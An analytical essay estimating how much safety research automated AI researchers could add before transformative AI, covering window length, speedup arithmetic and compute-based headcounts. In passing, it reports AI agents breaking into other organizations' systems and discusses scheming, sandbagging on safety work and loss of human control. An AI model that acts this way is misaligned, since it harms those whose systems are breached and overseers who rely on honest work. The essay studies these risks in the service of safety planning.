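# How much safety research AI systems could add just before transformative AI

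## What is being forecast, and in what units?

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. For most of the field's history, a small number of human researchers did all of this work. Several AI companies and many safety researchers now expect AI systems to do most of it, within a short period.

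The expectation that AI systems could add to safety research assumes that systems able to do good research will arrive before systems that humans cannot control. Once a system can do a researcher's job, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. If months or years then pass before the uncontrollable systems arrive, those copies could put more labor into safety than all human researchers had before them. People are trying to forecast how much research that labor would yield.

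Crunch time, or the window, is the period between AI systems that greatly speed up research and AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the name in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Crunch time overlaps with takeoff, the rise from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. The speed of a takeoff is measured in calendar time, and a fast takeoff leaves a short window. AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of the people who build AI systems, sets the pace because each generation helps to produce the next one sooner. The sequence leads up to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

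The window may open soon. Anthropic warned in filings for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #193* (November 2026).

### Where the idea comes from

In his 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that researchers first aim for an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, rather than aim directly for a complete solution. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try more things in parallel. Leike thought the field had more ideas than people to pursue them. Automation would remove that limit by letting an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment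 progress. Every forecast of AI safety labor relies on this conversion, because computing power can be counted.

Leike also saw a risk that AI progress would speed up just as AI systems began to help with alignment research. The daily work of experimental alignment research is much like that of AI research in general, so a system that helps with one will probably help with the other.

The dispute under the post was mostly about whether people can check alignment proposals. Leike held that judging an alignment idea is often easier than producing one. One reader responded by supposing that 2^200 texts of a certain length would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. A system that produces promising-looking texts at random would then have one chance in 2^100 of producing a correct one. Selecting more strictly by appearance would not improve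 those odds, though the reader thought it plausible that something else could. Another participant replied that such counting arguments apply equally to proposals written by people, which suggests that they miss what matters. Leike granted that humans would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones, and hoped that human reviewers with AI assistance could do it. The reader's figures are invented and leave out how a system arrives at its proposals, so I would not read them as a refutation. Still, AI labor adds to safety research only to the extent that somebody can tell whether its results are good.

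OpenAI adopted the idea as a program in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with a pledge of computing power and a four-year deadline. The program concerned superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and its immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In AXRP's episode *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, the host summarized the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Building that researcher was itself a large job. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to evaluate alone, and to automate the search for bad behavior and for its traces inside the model. It also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods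 would detect them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little computing power into the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do, and Greg Brockman, the president, answered that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed further departures, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and the cofounder John Schulman. Because the failure was organizational and came long before the deadline, it is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked, but better evidence that a company can announce such a plan and then not carry it out.

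Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike went to Anthropic, and Kirchner co-authored *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents carry out alignment research on their own.

*AI for AI safety* (March 2025) gives the fullest general statement. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, is a philosopher who has since moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems speed up the development of still better ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are safe so far to get better at handling the next ones, through alignment research, better risk assessment and better ways of slowing development down. The strategy is to keep the safety loop ahead of the capabilities loop, or to use it to hold the capabilities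 loop back. If safety work still depends on human labor and capabilities work does not, Carlsmith expects humans to run out of time, at least if the problem is fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

Carlsmith's essay also calls the most useful stretch of development the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but safeguards still leave them no way to take power from humanity. This is close to crunch time, but it puts more emphasis on how people can change the length of the period, which matters for forecasting. They can extend the sweet spot by improving safeguards or by developing AI more slowly once inside it, so its length depends partly on what they do. Carlsmith is not confident that the sweet spot exists, because systems might become dangerous as soon as they become useful. Even if it does, developers might pass through it too fast for it to matter,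 or fail to get the useful work out of the systems while they can.

Some people reject the strategy. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argue that it gets the order wrong because people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI systems to help with it. He also reports that, as of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, held that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. If either view is right, the amount of AI labor available hardly matters, because little of it would be usable.

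Carlsmith replied in April 2025 with *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for an AI system that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. Humans might also be able to build an MVP but be unable to get further without its help. I find this convincing as a comparison of the two routes to aligned superintelligence, but it does not show that either is feasible. Success would also depend on how much research was done with the MVP, and Carlsmith lists among the serious dangers that people get one and then lack the time, computing power or staff to do enough.

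The major AI companies now all rely on some version of the plan. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say publicly that AI systems will take a growing part in their safety work, though some are more explicit than others about expecting a crunch time. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how* describes automating safety research as many AI companies' main plan. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says automation becomes "increasingly important to let safety research keep pace". The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a more worried account, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call the approach a leading proposal and argue that it could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments of safety. They think this could happen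 even without scheming, an AI system's hidden pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, for example by doing poor safety work on purpose.

### Labor, speed and progress

One can measure the contribution of AI systems by the labor they add or by the progress that results. The two measures can differ by a large factor and are easy to confuse.

The unit of labor is the researcher-equivalent, which is the amount of AI labor that could replace one skilled human researcher working full time. Cotra uses "human equivalents" to mean the same thing. A thousand researcher-equivalents running for a year supply a thousand researcher-years.

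Progress needs two further terms. The speedup is the rate of research progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. An effective year is the progress a field would make in one calendar year without AI help. If the speedup stays constant, then

effective years = speedup × length of the window in years

so a 10x speedup that lasts six months gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 effective years. Half a year of that progress would have happened anyway, which leaves a gain of four and a half.

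Suppose a field of 1,000 human researchers gains 9,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor for six months (the numbers are made up). With ten times its former labor, the field uses 5,000 researcher-years in those six months, as much as the humans alone would supply in five years. This would amount to five effective years only if ten times the labor gave ten times the progress. Usually it gives less, because some steps have to wait for the results of others and people who work side by side duplicate each other's efforts. This shortfall is the parallelization penalty. There may also be a compute bottleneck, a limit set by the computing power available for experiments, which extra labor cannot remove. If the speedup after both effects is 4x, the 5,000 researcher-years yield two effective years.

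The claim that AI systems could outdo all earlier human safety work could therefore be true of the labor they put in but false of the progress they make.

Cotra describes crunch time in terms of speedups, though she doesn't use the word. She says that the AI progress people would otherwise expect over ten years might take a year or two, or even six months. Ten years of progress in two years is a 5x speedup, and in six months it is 20x. These figures are for AI development as a whole. Safety research could speed up by less, or perhaps by more, so using the same figures for it means assuming that it speeds up equally.

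A constant speedup is a simplification too. If AI systems keep improving through the window, most of the progress comes near the end. For example, if the speedup is 2x for three months, 5x for the next three and 20x for the last three, the total is 0.5 + 1.25 + 5 = 6.75 effective years, and nearly three quarters of it falls in the final three months. If the window closes three months early, the total drops to 1.75 effective years. Those last months are also when the systems are closest to being uncontrollable, and when their work most needs checking.

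The baseline is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Nobody can now observe the rate of progress "without AI help", because safety researchers already use AI tools; Cotra says that friends of hers in the field get big speedups from them. Every speedup must therefore be measured against a guess at that rate. The size of an effective year also depends on which field is meant, since a field with more people normally gets more done in a year.

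### What a forecast has to include

A forecast of the total depends on the length of the window, the number of researcher-equivalents that AI systems could supply during it, and the safety share, which is the fraction of available AI labor spent on safety research. It also requires a rule for converting that labor into progress. The rule may depend on the type of problem, because experiments can check the results of empirical safety research, while people must judge conceptual safety research by thinking about it, since neither experiment nor formal proof can readily settle it. Finally, the forecast must account for losses from the time people spend checking AI work, results they cannot trust, and delays in starting projects.

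Errors in some of these factors affect the total more than errors in others. If the speedup is constant, overestimating the length of the window by a factor of ten makes the total ten times too large. Overestimating labor by a factor of ten has a smaller effect because of the parallelization penalty. If progress grew with the square root of labor, for instance, the total would be about three times too large.

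The number affects which safety work people must do beforehand and which can wait. If AI systems will supply many effective years of experimental research, a human who does a little more of it now adds little, and would do better to work on whatever the systems will be bad at or will need before they can start. Cotra concludes that in many cases people should specialize now in what will be hardest for AI systems to do then. Her example is physical stockpiles against pandemics, which take a long time to build however good the planning is. If the total is small, most of the research has to come from people, and they have to begin early. In either case, methods for getting trustworthy work out of the first AI researchers cannot wait, since the rest of the AI systems' research depends on them. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* judged this task comparably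 important to doing alignment research directly. Another put about 30% probability on the view that the best opportunity for alignment work comes only once AI systems can do it, and that people should concentrate on making the most of that moment.

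## How long would the window last?

Effective years are the speedup multiplied by the window's length, so the total changes in proportion to the length assumed. Published estimates of the length range from a few months to several years, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they use different events to mark the window's start and end.

### Where the clock starts and stops

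On the loosest definition, the window opens when AI systems give researchers a large but partial boost. The evidence from Anthropic below suggests that this has probably happened already. Forecasters more often start from the automation of a whole job. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, starts with a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, a company that had one could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a similar milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

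The strictest definition starts the window when AI R&D is fully automated. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls a system that achieves this a superhuman AI researcher. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

The window ends when humans lose control of AI, which may not happen at the same time as superintelligence arrives. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse, among them the arrival of a given capability, the point of no return and a visible takeover. Most forecasts use superintelligence as a stand-in for the point of no return, which is hard to forecast because nobody may notice it at the time. This could overestimate how long the window lasts. Mowshowitz expects that once AI systems do all parts of the research, their results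 will probably become more misaligned with each round of development, in which case humans could lose control well before superintelligence.

A window of several months could still be useless if the AI systems available during it were bad at safety research. Cotra described such a case to 80,000 Hours, in which the first automated researchers are brilliant at one thing, such as making the next generation learn from less data, and poor at everything else. People would know they had six months left but would have no AI labor to use for safety. Like Leike, though, she thinks much safety research resembles the machine-learning research such systems are good at.

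### Estimates of about a year

In that interview, Cotra measures the window from full or nearly full automation of AI R&D to a superintelligence that humans could not control. Her default is about 12 months, and she speaks of a society that has been warned having 6, 12 or 18 months. She says the plan to use AI labor for safety needs the window to last at least six months or a year without any extraordinary slowdown, and that it fails if the jump to superintelligence takes days or weeks. Her default is therefore close to her minimum, so the plan could fail if the window is even somewhat shorter than she forecasts.

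Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar figure by a more explicit route. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stays fixed. For each step from there to superintelligence, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how much the AI systems of that stage would speed up research on AI software. A simulation then lets the speedup rise gradually from one milestone to the next. These are their medians, with 80% intervals for the human-only times:

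| Milestone | Date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speedup of AI software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | none | 2,000x |

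For the first row, they estimate a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do everything else a researcher does. If it lacks some skills, they estimate that adding them would take about two years of human work if new training environments are enough, as they might be. They guess about five years if those environments take much more computing power, or if the gap is a scientific problem that needs new methods. They suppose that coding gets about 100 times faster at this stage, but the overall speedup is only 5x because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

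The medians are reasonably consistent with each other. If the speedup rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the three steps take about 5, 4 and 2 months, or 11 in all, compared with 13 in the forecast. Medians of such lopsided distributions do not add up exactly. The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A separate group of four forecasters put the first step at a little over half a year, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

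In the forecast, the amount of safety research also depends heavily on when the window closes. If safety research sped up exactly as much as research on AI software, a window that closed at the superhuman AI researcher would last four months and contain about 4 effective years of safety research. One that closed at the superintelligent AI researcher would last eight months and contain 23, and if humans somehow kept control up to superintelligence, the window would last thirteen months and contain 118. From the first case to the last, the calendar time roughly triples while the research grows about thirtyfold. Almost all of the 118 years come from systems much better than any human researcher.

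Two other estimates describe the pace of progress instead of the time to an endpoint. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gave roughly a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate is four to five years of progress in a single year. The length of the window also depends on how far AI must advance before humans lose control. At Greenblatt's pace, five years of ordinary progress would take about a year, and fifteen would take at least three unless the pace kept rising. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson's estimates even allow for a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year.

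### The updates of November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration. Human researchers were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant.

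Several forecasters then moved their dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI would then be speeding progress up by about 1.7x, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, and Lifland fears that humanity could lose control within 3 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz reports.

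Cotra, who now works at METR, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. Her earlier default, given in an interview, was also twelve months, but counted from nearly full automation of AI R&D rather than from the present. In that interview, she expected AI better than top human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Mowshowitz relays a similar estimate from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

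These updates are less independent than they look, because Lifland and his coauthors name the METR report as the biggest single influence on them, and Cotra's post is a commentary on it. In the public version of the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that it is hard to say exactly how much.

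The same forecasters have also been wrong in both directions within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have delayed the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the preliminary figure was 75%. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most recent surprises have been toward faster progress, but a forecast that moves by years after one report could move again.

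### When progress feeds on itself

The short estimates depend on Carlsmith's capabilities loop, in which AI systems help find the algorithms that make their successors more capable. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows the loop.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research input, because the same chips do twice the work. If each doubling of research input yields exactly one doubling of software capability, every doubling takes as long as the one before. If it yields less, each doubling takes longer and progress dies down. If it yields more, each doubling takes less time. For example, if the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and the total stays under 20 months however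 many follow. Algorithms have limits, so this pattern would eventually stop, but a few doublings could be enough to close the window.

For the present situation, in which humans still do part of the research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general condition:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

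Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs also tripled. For the last term, data from the research group Epoch AI suggest that multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the ECI. Progress then becomes self-sustaining if the middle term exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive.

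Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 stands 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025 that gave engineers little clear benefit. In a later survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points works out to 9% per point. That is about three fifths of the gain needed for progress to sustain itself. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point had been rising and could cross the threshold in the near future.

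A loop below the threshold can still shorten the window. The condition is met only if AI progress would accelerate with no growth in chips or staff, but both are growing. METR's finding that progress has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with the September calculation, even though the two appear to conflict on whether an explosion is starting.

### The case for a longer window

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, although he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. The gap between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues comes largely from how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham's group think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they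 cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. If those are the true gains over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, close to Naam's range.

Later self-reports from inside Anthropic point the other way. Users of its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that doubling would satisfy the condition only if the new model were less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. Even then, a gain on the tasks people do overstates the gain for research as a whole, since labor is only one of its inputs. People also misjudge such gains, and an early controlled trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Still, Cotra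 calculates that doubling overall progress would take a similar gain, roughly a tenfold increase in the speed of researchers' labor. Together, these figures are the best available reply to the claim that the loop is too weak, though they rely on the redacted report and a rough model.

A loop that sustains itself for a while may still stop. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary loop a growth spurt. It ends when AI has improved the parts of the process it is good at and the remaining parts slow the whole process, or when an algorithm nears its natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also end it. METR saw no significant bottleneck of this sort at Anthropic, but the analysis behind that judgment is redacted.

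Data may be scarce as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why AI can supply its own training material in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers and keep the correct ones. This is harder in fields without such checks, so systems might need more human data there or a new way of learning from less of it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy, and an acceleration could stay confined to the narrow ones for some time.

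A narrow acceleration could help safety research. AI systems would speed up experiments on models while the broad abilities needed to escape human control lagged behind, so the window would last longer. But if safety research also needs those broad abilities, AI systems would contribute less during the extra time than its length suggests.

Naam's other argument is based on real work rather than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal records of the tasks its AI systems complete, measured by how long a human would need for them. At an 80% success rate, the length of these tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's benchmark trend implied. The records cover only four months at one company, and Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. But the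 data come from actual research work, and anyone who forecasts a window of a year or less has to explain why performance on that work would soon catch up with performance on the benchmarks.

The evidence supports a window of about a year from full automation as a serious possibility that people planning safety work should be ready for, but it does not show that a year is the maximum. Estimates of a longer window mostly predict when AI progress will fail to run away and seldom give a date at which control would be lost, so they cannot be averaged with the shorter estimates.

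### Speed against length

The abilities that let AI systems speed up safety research also shorten the window for doing it. A 3x speedup that lasts two years gives 6 effective years of research, while a 10x speedup that lasts six months gives 5. In this example, the longer window yields only 20% more research even though it lasts four times as long.

The two quantities are linked by the distance AI has to travel. Call that distance the number of years that AI development would take, without AI help, to get from the opening of the window to its close. The length of the window is this distance divided by the speedup of AI development. Multiplying by the speedup of safety research gives

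effective years of safety research = distance × (safety speedup ÷ AI development speedup)

If safety research and AI development speed up equally, the total safety research gained equals the distance, however fast the takeoff is. Suppose the distance is 6 years of AI development at the normal pace. Development at 3x covers it in two years and at 10x in a little over seven months, and in both cases safety research gains 6 effective years. If safety research speeds up only half as much as development, it gains 3 effective years in both cases. The total depends more on the ratio of the two speedups than on the pace of development, so a short window does not by itself imply little safety research.

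AI does not speed up some steps, and these take up a larger share of a short window. If developers need two months to move people and chips onto safety projects, the two-year window shrinks to 22 months, or 5.5 effective years, and the six-month window shrinks to four months, or 3.3 effective years. Laws and agreements between companies also take calendar time.

### Can people lengthen it?

The formula separates two reasons why a window might be long. AI could improve slowly because the systems do not help much with research, in which case they would not help much with safety work either. Developers could also deliberately slow AI development while the systems they already have work on safety, which would change the ratio. If AI development ran at a tenth of the speed it otherwise would and the safety speedup stayed the same, the total would rise tenfold.

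If there were a clear sign that AI was about to go from automated research to vastly superhuman ability in 12 months, Cotra would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer, so that it took 10 or 20 years. She prefers gradual progress to a decade-long pause because AI could jump ahead suddenly when the pause ended. Gradual progress would also let people decide at each step whether slightly stronger systems were worth having for protective work. The obstacle is competition, since a company that slows down alone can expect a rival to catch up.

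In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late that month, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that year, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both acted amid a series of incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The pauses show that a leading developer can halt valuable work at short notice when it sees a concrete danger, which had been far from certain.

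The pauses are weak evidence that anyone could lengthen the window much. Two weeks add about 4% to a 12-month window, while Cotra's tenfold stretch would add nine years. The pauses were also partial. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express, and its progress over the year to October was still nearly double the earlier rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Forces outside the industry could also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

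A pause's scope matters as much as its length. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would suspend other training of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A model that cannot use tools cannot run experiments, so such a pause gives human researchers more time but removes most of the AI labor that was supposed to use that time.

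## How many researcher-equivalents could AI systems supply?

The usual estimate starts from chips. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a system can run a great many copies. Their number depends on how much computing power the developer sets aside for running models, which the field calls inference, and on how much each copy needs:

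copies = computing power for inference ÷ computing power per running copy

researcher-equivalents = copies × speed × hours worked × quality

Speed, hours and quality are all relative to a skilled human researcher. Public estimates exist for everything except quality.

### The calculation with 2026 figures

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 equivalent is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

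Only part of that computing power would run AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, speculated to 80,000 Hours that a company that has automated its research would use one fifth of its computing power to run the AI workers, three fifths for experiments and one fifth for big training runs. One fifth of OpenAI's computing power is about 350,000 H100 equivalents.

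Chips run models at well below their rated speed. Epoch AI's October 2025 calculation, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, assumes 5 to 30% of the rated speed. At 12%, the 350,000 chips deliver about 8.3 × 10^19 operations per second.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 250 billion operations per token, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 12.5 trillion operations per second, so the chips can run about 6.6 million copies.

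The next step is to find how much human work those tokens replace. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour a human would have needed. At 300,000, a copy that writes 180,000 tokens an hour works at 0.6 times human speed. It also works all 168 hours of the week while a human works about 40, which multiplies its output by 4.2. The result is

6.6 million × 0.6 × 4.2 ≈ 17 million researcher-equivalents × quality

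The 50 tokens per second is an arbitrary choice that hardly affects the answer. A copy that runs twice as fast does twice the work but needs twice the computing power, so the company can run only half as many. The other inputs do affect it:

| Input | Range | Factor between low and high result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents | 1.75 |
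| Share of rated chip speed achieved | 5 to 30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 33 |

The exchange rate between tokens and human hours affects the total most, with the possible exception of the quality of the work, which nobody has measured for research as a whole. The lowest rate comes from Epoch AI's other method, which assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words per minute and that each word of thought is worth as much as a word from the model. That rate gives a total of nearly 170 million, while the rate from the most expensive METR tasks gives 5 million. Neither rate is based on research work.

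Other methods give smaller totals. Epoch AI's own calculation, based on 480,000 H100 equivalents, gave 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, the same 350,000 chips would do the work of about 3 million people.

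Memory may be a tighter limit than processing power, because each running agent has to keep its working context in memory. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If one company had a tenth of that memory and used a fifth of its share to run AI researchers, it could run 0.7 to 3.4 million of them. That is fewer than the 6.6 million above, even though the stock of chips would be several times larger by then.

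### The published headcounts

Tom Davidson made one of the earlier estimates in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. He calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the computing power it had used to train the model. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over an assumed four months, or 3 × 10^18 per second. GPT-4 needed roughly 10^12 operations per token, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, or ten per second for each copy.

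Model size cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running does, so a company that trains on D tokens in T seconds can afterwards generate about 3D/T tokens per second. Larger models normally train on more data, so Davidson expected the number of copies to rise with each generation. Assuming that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the model before, he projected tens of millions of copies of GPT-6. If each token was worth a tenth of a second of an OpenAI researcher's thought, the company's research staff would grow 100,000-fold.

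With so many copies, AI systems could match the total output of human researchers well before any single copy was as good as a human. Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers and can run 3 million copies. If labor simply added up, the copies would match the staff once each could do a thousandth of a researcher's work. Labor does not add up so neatly, but having many copies would still make up for some lack of individual ability. The first AI research workforce would probably consist of many mediocre researchers who write at great length, and their work should be easier for people to monitor than that of a few brilliant ones.

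Later estimates allow for copies that think faster than people. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Greenblatt gives a much lower figure of 20,000 top researchers, also at 50 times human speed. Cotra has used a figure of 100,000 human equivalents, to be divided between safety and other work, but as an illustration rather than a forecast.

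| Estimate | Copies | Speed relative to a human | Researcher-equivalents before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-6 | tens of millions | 1x | tens of millions |
| Amodei, about 2027 | millions | 10x to 100x | tens to hundreds of millions |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | not separated from speed | not separated from copies | 7 million, on tasks AI can already do |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50x | 50 million |
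| Greenblatt | 20,000 | 50x | 1 million |
| Cotra, illustration | not given | not given | 100,000 |

The largest of these numbers is more than a thousand times the smallest, but they measure different things. Epoch AI counted work that GPT-5 could already do, while Greenblatt counted people at the top of the field. The sources also assume different human speeds. AI 2027 treats 500 words per second as 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at ten words per second. At Epoch AI's slower rate, it would be nearly 80 times human speed.

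The 17 million calculated above is compatible with the two lowest figures, Greenblatt's 1 million and Cotra's 100,000, if top-level research takes many more tokens per hour of human work than METR's software tasks. On the same chips, 17 times as many tokens would give Greenblatt's figure, and 170 times as many would give Cotra's. Ratios this high are plausible for the first systems to reach a new level, which often get there by using a lot of computing power on each problem.

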